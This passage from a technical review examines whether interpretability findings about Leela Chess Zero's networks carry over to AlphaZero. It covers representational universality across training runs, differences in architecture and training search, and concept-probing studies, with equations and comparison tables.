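The two bracketed sums are exactly the Pizza coordinates, so every neuron with this frequency carries a mixture of the same two numbers, whatever its value of $\phi$. Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts tended to match, both in the design that supposedly learns the Clock and in the one that supposedly learns the Pizza. In both the Clock network and the Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons sharing a frequency.

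This substantially weakens the counterexample, but it doesn't restore strong universality. A fourth design, which joins the two inputs end to end instead of adding them, had shifts that did not match, and its first layer formed a four-dimensional doughnut instead of a flat disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same family because the disc is a projection of the doughnut. Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. Anyone who infers that a mechanism found in Leela also exists in AlphaZero needs to specify that level of detail, because a broad description is more likely to hold for both networks but is less informative about either.

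### Evidence from larger networks

Studies of image and language models now cover far more networks than the arithmetic studies did, though the tasks are much harder to analyse completely. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, cites findings of similar representations across seeds, network widths and architectures. The similarity tends to grow with a model's size and performance. If that trend extends to games, strong agents such as AlphaZero and Leela should have more similar representations than weak ones do.

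Some similarity could arise because all the networks receive the same inputs. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) tests this with 162 trained vision models. Their average universality score was 0.196, compared with 0.031 for a baseline without learning. Untrained networks shared some structure, but it was very different from what the trained models had in common. The trained models' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.112, so learning produced both shared and unshared structure.

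Features shared between models can be enough to do most of a task. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (ICML 2026) looks for features that pairs of large vision models have in common. A few hundred shared features per pair gave 89–98% of the classification accuracy of the full circuits in both models. This is the most encouraging of these results for studying copies, because it concerns computations as well as stored information. But the method needs access to both models, and classifying an image may require less specific mechanisms than choosing a chess move.

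Attention heads seem to be less consistent. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained language models in 26 configurations, with 50 runs of each smaller one and five of each 12-layer one. For head $i$ in one run, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other run and averaged the results:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m} \max_j \bar{s}_{ij}^{(m,n)}$$

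Here $N$ is the number of runs, $m$ is the run containing head $i$, and $\bar{s}_{ij}^{(m,n)}$ is the average similarity between head $i$'s attention pattern and that of head $j$ in run $n$. In an eight-layer model, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were generally the least stable, and the dip was larger in deeper models.

Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads can have fairly similar patterns, and taking the best match raises the score further. A score of 0.70 therefore does not mean that 70% of the heads have a counterpart, and the lack of good matches in the middle layers may be worse than it appears from the score. Leela's network is also a transformer, and the head that Jenner and colleagues linked to look-ahead is in its twelfth layer. Bali and colleagues studied language models with at most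 124 million parameters, so their figures do not apply directly to Leela, but their results are a good reason to look for that head's counterpart in other runs.

The same experiments are a clear example of underspecification. When Bali and colleagues replaced the Adam training algorithm with AdamW, which handles the penalty on large weights differently, attention heads in the deeper models became much more consistent between runs. The models' ability to predict text hardly changed, so comparing performance alone would not have revealed this effect.

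Bali and colleagues also found that the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. They used a different similarity measure for it, so the sizes of the two effects are hard to compare, but the result fits the pattern in AlphaZero, where probes could recover the same information from different runs. Networks can reach similar intermediate results through different components.

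### When the tools cause the disagreement

Some apparent differences between runs come from the way researchers compare them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues, from a small transformer and the language model Pythia-70m, that two runs learn the same features but point them in different directions. If the second network's activations are $h' = Rh$, where $R$ is a rotation, then a probe $w$ for the first network gives the same reading as a rotated probe on the second:

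$$w^{\top}h = (Rw)^{\top}h'$$

The original probe would fail on the second network even though that network encodes the information. Finding the rotation $R$ requires activations from both networks on the same inputs, so nobody outside DeepMind can use this method to convert a Leela probe into an AlphaZero probe. Leela and AlphaZero also have different architectures, so a simple rotation may not relate their activations.

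Other tools themselves vary from run to run. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports how many features had a match when an autoencoder was retrained with a new seed: 91.8% for autoencoders with 512 features, but only 54.5% for those with 32,768. A researcher who used the larger size to compare two game-playing agents could therefore find that almost half the features lacked a match even if the agents were identical. The baseline for such comparisons has to include the tool's own variation, which one can measure by applying the tool twice to the same network.

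Visual comparisons, by contrast, can make runs look more alike than they are. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes "an astonishing degree of universality" in the large-scale structure of four small language models, based largely on two-dimensional maps of their internal responses. The maps also differed in places, and the researchers did not study three of the four models closely enough to explain why.

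Applying these studies' results to games is risky because two runs of an image or language model usually learn from the same fixed dataset, which pushes them towards the same features. Each AlphaZero run generates its own training games, so a run that starts playing the Berlin Defence more often trains on more Berlin positions and fewer of the alternatives. Early differences can then affect everything the network learns later. Researchers could test this directly by training several networks on one fixed set of games from Leela's public data and several more by separate self-play, then comparing how much each group varies.

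## How Leela Chess Zero differs from AlphaZero

Repeated runs of AlphaZero differ only by chance, but Leela's developers have also changed the architecture, training data and search several times. How closely Leela resembles AlphaZero therefore depends on the Leela network. Jenner and colleagues studied T82-768x15x24h (T82), which, as its name indicates, uses 768 numbers for each square of the board and has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) studies the same network and describes its design and search settings in detail.

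### Leela's networks since 2018

Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, started Leela as a chess version of Leela Zero, Gian-Carlo Pascutto's open-source Go program. Its early networks were convolutional, like AlphaZero's. The Chessprogramming wiki lists four sizes: 64×6, 128×10, 192×15 and 256×20. The first number is the number of filters, which are small pattern detectors that slide over the board, and the second is the number of blocks, which are pairs of convolutions. The largest network has the same dimensions as AlphaZero's.

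Leela's developers then added a component called squeeze-and-excitation to the blocks. It averages each channel over the whole board and uses the averages to strengthen or weaken channels everywhere. This lets distant squares influence each other in a way that AlphaZero lacks. A 256×20 network without this component would be the closest match to AlphaZero.

Leela's convolutional networks were already very strong. In the Top Chess Engine Championship, Leela lost the final to Stockfish by a single point in early 2019, then beat it in the finals of May 2019 and April 2020. The project switched to transformers in 2022. T82 was its strongest officially supported network when Jenner and colleagues began their work, but the newer transformers BT3 and BT4 had overtaken it by the time the paper was published. Sandmann and colleagues, citing the championship's 2026 season, call Leela the strongest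 neural chess engine available. The developers want to build a strong engine rather than a faithful copy of AlphaZero, and their improvements have made Leela less like it.

The older networks are therefore the better copies, but neither team examined the internals of one. Jenner and colleagues used a tiny convolutional network, Little Demon 2, with 390,000 parameters, but only to filter out easy puzzles and choose changes to positions. Sandmann and colleagues extended one of their analyses to four more Leela networks, all of them transformers. The two studies leave open whether a network with AlphaZero's architecture learns look-ahead. Outsiders could test this on a 256×20 network without DeepMind's help.

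### How information crosses the board

The AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied has 20 layers, each holding 256 numbers for every square. From the second layer on, each layer adds something to the previous layer's activations $\mathbf{z}^{l-1}$:

$$\mathbf{z}^l = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{z}^{l-1} + g^l(\mathbf{z}^{l-1})\right)$$

Here $g^l$ consists of two 3×3 convolutions, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A 3×3 convolution computes a square's new values from that square and its eight neighbours, so information travels at most one square per convolution. Information from a1 can reach h8, seven diagonal steps away, by the fourth layer. A 20-layer network can send information across the board and back more than once, but the information has to pass through the squares in between.

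In T82, every square can read from every other square within a single layer. For each head, the weight that square $i$ gives to square $j$ is

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i^{\top}k_j}{\sqrt{32}} + S_{ij}\right)$$

The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ come from the contents of the two squares. The extra term $S_{ij}$ comes from *smolgen*, a component that Leela's developers invented. Smolgen compresses all 64 squares into one vector, then uses that vector to compute an adjustment for every pair of squares in each of the 24 heads, or $24 \times 64 \times 64 = 98{,}304$ numbers per layer. A piece on the far side of the board can therefore change how much information passes between two other squares.

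Silver and colleagues at DeepMind wrote in their 2017 preprint that convolutional networks suit chess less well than they suit Go, partly because a queen can cross the whole board in one move and partly because some rules, such as a pawn's double step, depend on the square.

| | AlphaZero | T82 |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 20 convolutional layers | 15 transformer layers |
| Numbers per layer | 64 × 256 = 16,384 | 64 × 768 = 49,152 |
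| Reach | One square per convolution | Whole board per layer |
| Weights | About 23 million in the body | 95 or 109 million |
| Input | 119 planes | 112 planes and a map of possible moves |
| Move output | Starting square, direction and distance | Starting square and destination |
| Result output | One number | Probabilities of a win, draw and loss |
| Other output | None | Number of moves left |

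AlphaZero's network has an estimated 23 million parameters, based on about 40 convolutions with $3 \times 3 \times 256 \times 256 \approx 590{,}000$ weights each. For Leela's T82 network, Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters and Sandmann and colleagues about 95 million, possibly because they count weights shared between layers differently. By either count, T82 is more than four times the size of AlphaZero's network, so AlphaZero may lack abilities that need the extra capacity.

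The difference in architecture casts far more doubt on claims about mechanism and location in AlphaZero than on the claim that it looks ahead at all. In one of Jenner and colleagues' examples, White plays a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. T82 can carry information from h4 to g6 through one attention head. These squares are two steps apart, so AlphaZero could carry the same information in a single layer. But a convolution always applies the same weights to the same neighbours, whereas an attention head can select different squares in different positions. AlphaZero would have to select them in some other way, for instance by spreading the information widely and ignoring it where it is irrelevant.

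Only some of the experiments could be repeated on AlphaZero's convolutional network. Its activations also belong to particular squares, so a researcher could patch one square at a time or train a probe on pairs of squares. Cutting a connection inside an attention head has no direct equivalent in AlphaZero. Some tools work on AlphaZero but not on T82. For example, the factorisation that McGrath and colleagues applied to AlphaZero needs activations that are never negative. ReLU guarantees this in AlphaZero, but T82's layers also produce negative values.

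### Moves, results and past positions

The two networks also express moves differently, which could affect where they store information about future ones. AlphaZero's policy head gives each starting square 73 scores: 56 for moves of one to seven squares in eight directions, 8 for knight moves and 9 for promotions to a knight, bishop or rook. T82 computes one vector for each square as a starting point, $a_i$, and one for each square as a destination, $b_j$, and scores an ordinary move from $i$ to $j$ as

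$$\ell_{ij} = a_i^{\top} b_j$$

This score depends only on the final activations at those two squares. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that T82 would also represent future moves at their starting squares or destinations. They found the information mainly at the destinations, and they don't know why. AlphaZero assigns the score to the move's starting square, so information about a future move might well be there instead. A researcher who repeated the Leela experiment on AlphaZero and checked only destinations could miss it.

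Silver and colleagues also tried a plain list of moves in place of the 73 scores per square. The final result was almost identical, though training was slightly slower. The output format therefore matters little for playing strength, but networks that play equally well may still store information in different places.

AlphaZero's value head outputs a single expected result. T82's outputs three probabilities, from which the search computes

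$$v = P(\text{win}) - P(\text{loss})$$

A certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing both give $v = 0$. T82 has to tell them apart to do well in training, but AlphaZero's value loss treats them as the same. If a probe found that T82 represents how risky or drawish a position is, this would be weak evidence that AlphaZero does, even though the concept is natural in chess. The third head, which predicts the number of moves left in the game, creates a similar problem, because T82 had to learn something about game length and AlphaZero was not directly trained to.

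The inputs are more similar, since both networks receive the current position and the seven before it as a stack of 8×8 planes, most of which mark where one kind of piece stands. AlphaZero's planes also include the number of moves played so far. T82 instead receives a more useful input, which lists, for every square, the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move on an empty board. Jenner and colleagues found many attention heads in T82 that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. The list makes this geometry easier for T82 to learn, so these heads provide little evidence about how AlphaZero's layers represent the way pieces move.

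Jenner and colleagues needed altered positions for activation patching, but a position with a pawn added by hand has no real history of past positions to give the network. They tried leaving the history blank, repeating the current position and inventing a legal history. T82's output usually changed little, but in some positions it changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify. They therefore fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further) until it behaved the same with or without a history. The fine-tuned network was as strong as the original T82 on their puzzles and in games against it.

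The network in their experiments is thus a modified copy of T82. Their evidence that fine-tuning did not change its mechanisms is anecdotal. Some heads they had interpreted before fine-tuning still seemed to serve the same function afterwards. Sandmann and colleagues ran a better check. They downloaded the game each puzzle came from, gave the unmodified T82 the real history, and found broadly similar signs of look-ahead. The fine-tuning is therefore a minor concern compared with the change of architecture.

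### Whose games each network learned from

AlphaZero learns from its own recent games. In the version that McGrath and colleagues studied, a newer network began playing the games after every 1,000 training steps, and training drew on the latest million positions. According to Jenner and colleagues, Leela's developers instead trained T82 by supervised learning, fitting it to a fixed set of search results from an earlier Leela model.

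Sandmann and colleagues describe Leela's training games as self-play, which is consistent with this if an earlier network played against itself and the developers then trained T82 on the records. They write that "a Leela network" guides the search in those games, without saying that it is T82, and they refer separately to the run that generated T82's training data.

In both cases the policy head learns to imitate a search. If $\theta$ stands for the weights in training, AlphaZero reduces

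$$-\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\theta'}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}_\theta$$

where $\theta'$ is a recent version of $\theta$. For T82, the search distribution comes from a different network with weights $\phi$:

$$-\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\phi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p}_\theta$$

Jenner and colleagues consider the two objectives similar. They probably are similar enough for claims about look-ahead, since both reward a network for finding in one pass what a search found in hundreds of steps, but the difference matters more for other claims.

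AlphaZero's first games were close to random, and its training targets improved as it did. The targets for Leela's T82 network could come from a strong player from the first step. Even if both networks end up with the same concepts, when a concept appears during training in one does not reliably predict when it appears in the other.

An AlphaZero run that starts to favour the Berlin Defence does so because of its own history, but T82 could inherit such an arbitrary preference from the network that played its training games. Two Leela networks trained on the same games could also share the preference, so they would be weaker evidence of how often a property occurs than two separate runs. The four extra networks that Sandmann and colleagues examined come from several training generations, which makes them more informative than four networks trained on the same games.

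T82 also could not learn from its own mistakes, because they had no effect on the games in its training data. In contrast, if AlphaZero's network undervalues a certain kind of attack, AlphaZero may lose games as a result, and the next round of training can correct the error. A weakness in T82 is therefore unreliable evidence about AlphaZero's weaknesses.

It is hard to compare how much training AlphaZero and Leela had. The original AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in training, using about 45,000 chip-hours. McGrath and colleagues' version probably played far more. It trained for a million steps on 4,096 positions each and used at most 30 positions per game on average, which implies at least 137 million games. For Leela, the Chessprogramming wiki lists a November 2018 forum post whose title mentions 10 million games and 330 networks, but it is unclear whether this covers one training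 run or several. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Sandmann and colleagues report the number of games or amount of computation used to train T82, so their papers don't show whether it had more or less training than AlphaZero.

### Search during training

The policy heads of both systems learn from searches, so the settings of those searches shape what the networks learn. At each step the search follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

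$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N_a}$$

where $Q_a$ is the move's average result so far, $P_a$ is its probability from the policy head, $N_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the total for all moves in the position, and $c$ controls how much the search explores. Leela uses the same basic rule as AlphaZero but changes what goes into it.

| Setting | AlphaZero | Run that produced T82's data |
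|---|---|---|
| Length of search | 800 simulations | Until the visit counts settle, up to 10,000 visits |
| Noise share $\varepsilon$ | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Noise concentration $\alpha$ | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Policy temperature | None described | 1.45 |
| Bonus for quick wins | None | Up to 0.2 |
| Choice of move | Random in proportion to visits for 30 half-moves, then the most visited | Random, with less randomness after the first moves |
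| Resignation | In 80% of games, at an expected score of 5% or less | Not given by Sandmann and colleagues |

The noise makes the search try moves that the policy head considers unlikely. At the first position of each search, it replaces $P_a$ with

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P_a + \varepsilon\,\eta_a$$

where $\eta$ is a random distribution over the legal moves. A smaller $\alpha$ concentrates the noise on fewer moves, so Leela's noise is both weaker and narrower than AlphaZero's. Two other settings work against this. A temperature of 1.45 flattens the policy head's distribution, so that two moves with probabilities of 90% and 10% enter the search at about 82% and 18%. The search also treats untried moves in the current position as certain wins until it has tried them, and as a result it evaluates every legal move at least once in practice.

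AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for every position, but Leela checks the distribution of visits every 100 visits and stops searching once it has almost stopped changing, so difficult positions can get longer searches. When Sandmann and colleagues reran this procedure on two sets of hard puzzles, using T82 itself, the median search took 809 visits on one set and 861 on the other, close to AlphaZero's 800. Ordinary positions in training games may need more or fewer visits.

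These settings give little reason to doubt that both networks learn the same broad chess concepts, but they could change how much probability each network gives to an unlikely sacrifice, because a move the search rarely tries will also be rare in the network's training targets. Nobody has yet trained networks that differ only in these settings and compared their internals, so the size of the effect is unknown.

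The bonus for quick wins uses the moves-left head to adjust a move's score by up to 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, so T82 learned from searches that favoured shorter wins. AlphaZero's reward is the same for a win in 20 moves as for one in 100. If researchers found that T82 prefers quick wins, they couldn't assume that AlphaZero does too, because Leela's developers built that preference into Leela's search.

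Resignation affects what a network learns about endgames. AlphaZero played out 20% of its training games and resigned the rest once its expected score fell to 5%, so it trained on relatively few positions in which one side was completely lost. If Leela's training games usually continued for longer, T82 would have had more practice at winning from such positions, and findings about how T82 plays them would be risky to apply to AlphaZero.

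### Errors that search removes

Leela's network makes mistakes that the full engine corrects within a few evaluations. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 hard puzzles in which an earlier layer of T82 favoured the right solution but the final output did not. They ran the engine on these and, for comparison, on 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, with different limits on the number of positions searched. With a limit of one, the engine plays the policy head's first choice, so the first column follows from how they chose the puzzles.

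| Puzzles | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the network | 0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Solved by the network | 100% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100% | 100% |

Most of these errors are in the policy head. In 97% of the missed puzzles, T82's value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the network's move. The correct move therefore scored higher as soon as the search tried it, and a low probability from the policy head only delayed this.

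Errors in the value head are harder to correct. Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search used in training on every missed puzzle, and it still favoured a wrong move in 49 of them. In most of these, the value head rated the position after the winning move as lost, so the search mostly explored other moves. Searching more positions helps less here because the evaluations are misleading.

In the same experiment, T82 fell far short of its training target on the puzzles it missed. The training search gave the correct move an average of 93% of its visits, but T82 gave that move a median probability of only 16%. It is unknown whether AlphaZero's network has the same weakness. AlphaZero's architecture and training games are different, and the puzzles are an unusual sample, with many sacrifices that would be mistakes in most positions.

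DeepMind's published games can't show whether AlphaZero's network shares these errors. Leela's search had corrected all but 1% of them by the time it had searched 2,048 positions. At about 60,000 positions per second, AlphaZero would search that many in roughly 0.03 seconds, so its network could make every one of these errors without any of them appearing in games played at normal speed.

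## Chess concepts in AlphaZero and in open engines

DeepMind researchers have twice studied the activations of AlphaZero's network. McGrath and colleagues tested whether it encodes concepts that chess players already use, and a later team looked for concepts unknown to players. Outside researchers have since probed Leela and other open agents in similar ways, so concepts offer the most direct comparison available between AlphaZero and its copies.

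### How DeepMind probed AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function $c$ that turns a position into a number. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, which evaluates positions with a hand-written formula. Its terms include material, mobility, king safety, space and threats, and many have separate values for White, Black and the total. McGrath and colleagues also programmed 116 concepts of their own, such as whether the side to move is in check or can capture the opponent's queen.

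They fitted a new probe for each concept at every layer, and repeated this for networks saved at different points in training. Written out in full, the penalised error that each probe's weights $w$ minimise is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g_w(x_{d,i}) - c_i\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

where $x_{d,i}$ holds the activations after layer $d$ for position $i$, $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For yes-or-no concepts, the logistic function squeezes the probe's linear output between 0 and 1:

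$$g_w(x_d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^{\top}[x_d,\,1]}}$$

The positions came from 100,000 randomly chosen games in ChessBase's archive of human chess. For yes-or-no concepts, the team used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" positions, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for rare concepts.

They scored numerical probes by $r^2$, the share of the concept's variation that the probe predicts. For binary probes, they rescaled the accuracy $a$ to $2a - 1$, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

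The raw input already determines the value of every concept, so the network can only rearrange that information so that a linear function can compute the value. The team therefore needed the raw input and an untrained network as baselines. They also trained probes on random labels, which scored zero everywhere.

### What became readable, and when

Many concepts were hard to detect in the network's activations until about 32,000 training steps, when their probe scores began to rise quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose through the early blocks and levelled off by about block 10 of 20. The later blocks may be choosing a move or computing things that are not on McGrath and colleagues' list of concepts. When the team broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using labels, most of the patterns in later layers remained unexplained. Concept probes therefore reveal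 least about the later half of the network, which is closest to its decisions.

AlphaZero's play improved sharply over the same period. The network saved at 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the one saved at 16,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, analysed these games before seeing the team's other results. He concluded that the earlier network had only a crude understanding of what pieces are worth.

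The team also predicted the value head's output from six Stockfish terms. Material and space had a detectable effect after 2,000 training steps, but king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000. The sixth term, imbalance, adjusts each piece's value according to which other pieces are on the board. Probes could detect it in the early layers but not in the last block, and it had almost no weight in predicting the trained network's evaluation. AlphaZero's network thus contains at least one detectable concept that seems to have little direct effect on how it evaluates positions.

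Some concepts became harder to read with linear probes as AlphaZero grew stronger. The score for Stockfish's threats term rose and then fell, and after about 100,000 training steps the material term became harder to read from the later layers. AlphaZero may have begun storing this information in a form that linear probes cannot read, so these declines do not show that it stopped using the concepts.

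Pálsson and Björnsson (2024), in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, showed that a linear probe can miss information that a network contains. They trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild the board from them. As training continued, a linear probe got worse at reading from the 32 numbers whether White had a queen. The rebuilt board still contained this information, so the 32 numbers must have contained it too. A small neural network used as a probe tracked it better.

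### Looking for concepts that humans lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's plans instead of a list of human concepts. They used the full program, including its search. In a given position, the search produces a preferred line of play and worse alternatives. The team looked for a direction $v$ in the activations that separates the two:

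$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^{\top}x_t^{+} \geq v^{\top}x_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \leq T$$

Here $x_t^{+}$ holds the network's activations after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $x_t^{-}$ holds those after $t$ moves of a worse line. A vector of zeros satisfies the inequalities as written, so a working version needs some minimum gap. If AlphaZero's plan is to prevent something, the inequality reverses. The problem is *convex*, so any locally best solution is also the best overall.

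Most directions found this way are of little interest, so the team filtered them. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Then they tested whether each concept was *teachable*. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions, to imitate the final version on some of those positions. If the concept is teachable, this training should improve the earlier version's choices in the remaining positions more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games does. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

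The second filter tested for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, once using positions from its own games and once using positions from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both filters. This measure of novelty depends on how AlphaZero represents human games, so a concept that passes could still be familiar to some players.

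Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

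In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with its bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had moved it directly. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight, a sacrifice that works only because the pawn has moved.

All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence that they learned the specific concepts is limited. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level for three and got worse for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But whole-number changes that fit these figures have a standard error of at least 0.32 when calculated across concepts in the usual way. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, instead of the roughly seven implied by the reported error.

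The puzzles also varied in difficulty, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the possibility of priming, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. The grandmasters had no comparison group, although the test on earlier versions of AlphaZero included one trained on random positions. A second group of players who studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped separate learning from priming.

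The study provides no evidence about whether Leela has these concepts, since the only networks it taught were earlier versions of AlphaZero. It published the grandmasters' puzzles, so anyone can test Leela on them. If Leela chose AlphaZero's moves, that might only mean both engines find strong moves. A fair test would also include an engine of similar strength but a different design, to see whether Leela agrees with AlphaZero more often than that engine does.

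### Probes on Leela

Hammersborg and Strümke (2024), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, come closest to repeating DeepMind's probing study on an open copy. They used Leela networks (the T30 series, according to their 2023 preprint) with the same architecture as AlphaZero, 20 convolutional blocks. Their comparison is therefore not complicated by a change to a transformer, as the look-ahead findings on T82 are.

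They probed eight yes-or-no concepts, including check, threats to either queen and doubled pawns, at every block of 12 networks saved during training. They report a "striking similarity" to DeepMind's results for all eight. Leela's network first learned to represent check strongly, then quickly learned threats to the queens. Concepts about pawns were represented more strongly in earlier layers. Leela's saved networks do not correspond to particular AlphaZero training steps, so only the order in which concepts appear can be compared.

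This is good evidence that T30 and AlphaZero both encode these simple concepts. But Hammersborg and Strümke judged the similarity by looking at graphs, and they did not say which positions they used. They also did not probe any of Stockfish's numerical terms, so they could not check whether threats become harder to read late in Leela's training too.

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, probed Leela for Stockfish 8's evaluation terms as part of a system for writing chess commentary. They used a network called T78 and examined only layer 40, the last before its policy and value heads. For each of these concepts, they took the highest-scoring 5% and lowest-scoring 5% of 200,000 positions from Lichess's database and used a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Accuracy averaged 91%, ranging from 74% for White's queens to 100% for space.

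These figures look high partly because the test leaves out the middle 90% of positions. Suppose that the concept and the probe's readings follow a normal distribution and have correlation $\rho$. The probability that the probe puts a position in the correct group is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\rho\,|c|}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

where $c$ is the concept's value in standard deviations from the mean and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaged over the two extreme groups, an $r^2$ of only 0.36 gives an accuracy of about 93%, and an $r^2$ of 0.15 gives about 80%. Real chess concepts don't follow a normal distribution exactly, but the example shows why an accuracy from this test cannot be compared directly with DeepMind's $r^2$.

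| Concept | Network | Positions | Metric | Layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check, threatened queens, doubled pawns | AlphaZero | Human games | Accuracy above chance | All 20 blocks | Shown in graphs |
| Same | Leela T30 | Not specified | Accuracy above chance | All 20 blocks | Graphs look very similar |
| Threats | AlphaZero | Human games | $r^2$ | All 20 blocks | Rises, then falls late in training |
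| Threats | Leela T78 | Lichess, extremes only | Accuracy | Last | 93% for each side |
| Material | AlphaZero | Human games | $r^2$ | Later blocks | Falls after about 100,000 steps |
| Material | Leela T78 | Lichess, extremes only | Accuracy | Last | 93% |
| Imbalance | AlphaZero | Human games | $r^2$ | Last block | Not readable |
| Imbalance | Leela T78 | Lichess, extremes only | Accuracy | Last | 80% |

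Only the comparison with T30 uses the same metric and layers for both networks. The results for imbalance may not conflict, although they seem to, because an accuracy of 80% on T78's easier test could correspond to a very low $r^2$. So there is no good evidence on whether Leela matches AlphaZero for the numerical terms.

Sparse autoencoders could in principle find concepts in Leela that nobody thought to list. For activations $x$ and features $f$, they train on the loss

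$$\lVert x - \hat{x}(f)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$$

where $\hat{x}(f)$ is the reconstruction of $x$ from the features. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies a version of this method to chess. But the features have no labels, so there is no score to set beside DeepMind's results.

### Readable concepts and useful concepts

A concept that probes can easily detect may contribute little to a network's play. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this in Stockfish, whose newer versions evaluate positions with a small neural network. They trained several copies of this network, each without any positions that contained a particular concept, and had each copy play 9,000 games against one trained on all the positions.

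Leaving out positions where only one side had a queen lowered the rating by 31.6 points. The drop was 21.7 points for positions where only one side had a pair of bishops and 10.0 for a pair of knights. Leaving out positions with exactly five pawns on dark squares, a deliberately pointless concept, lowered the rating by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error.

The probes' accuracy was only moderately correlated with these losses (0.68 to 0.73, depending on the type of probe). The probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair almost equally well, though the bishop pair was worth about twice as many rating points. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network, one of DeepMind's baselines, did not make it a better predictor. The fall in accuracy when training left the concept out was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.92 for neural-network probes. With only six concepts,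 all of these correlations are rough.

Outsiders could run this experiment on a Leela-style network, but it would take much more computation because they would have to retrain the network for every concept. The Stockfish networks in the study also learned from positions generated by Leela, so any concept they share with Leela could come from the training data.

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (2023), Pálsson and Björnsson found that Stockfish's network treats king safety differently from Stockfish's old hand-written formula. The same could be true of AlphaZero. A probe trained on Stockfish 8's definition of king safety measures how well AlphaZero's network matches that definition, so a low score might just mean that the network has a better one.

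Studies of other games and networks find similar patterns in where concepts appear:

- **Hex.** In this board game, players try to connect opposite sides of the board. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, trained linear probes on every layer of an AlphaZero-style agent. The middle layers encoded long-term plans and the final layers short-term plans for the endgame. The agent's search also discovered concepts before its network encoded them.
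- **Go.** Pálsson and Björnsson summarise a 2022 study by Tomlin, He and Klein, who took keywords from human commentary on Go games. Linear probes read the ideas behind these keywords best in later layers, and simple patterns of stones best in earlier ones.
- **Small chess variants.** Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, used DeepMind's method on two agents they had trained themselves. They probed four concepts, using 250,000 positions with each concept and 250,000 without. These positions came from the agents' own games because no archive of human games exists for the variants.
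- **A chess transformer.** *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports accuracies of up to 85% for human concepts in the early layers and lower ones in deeper layers. Accuracy also dropped in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

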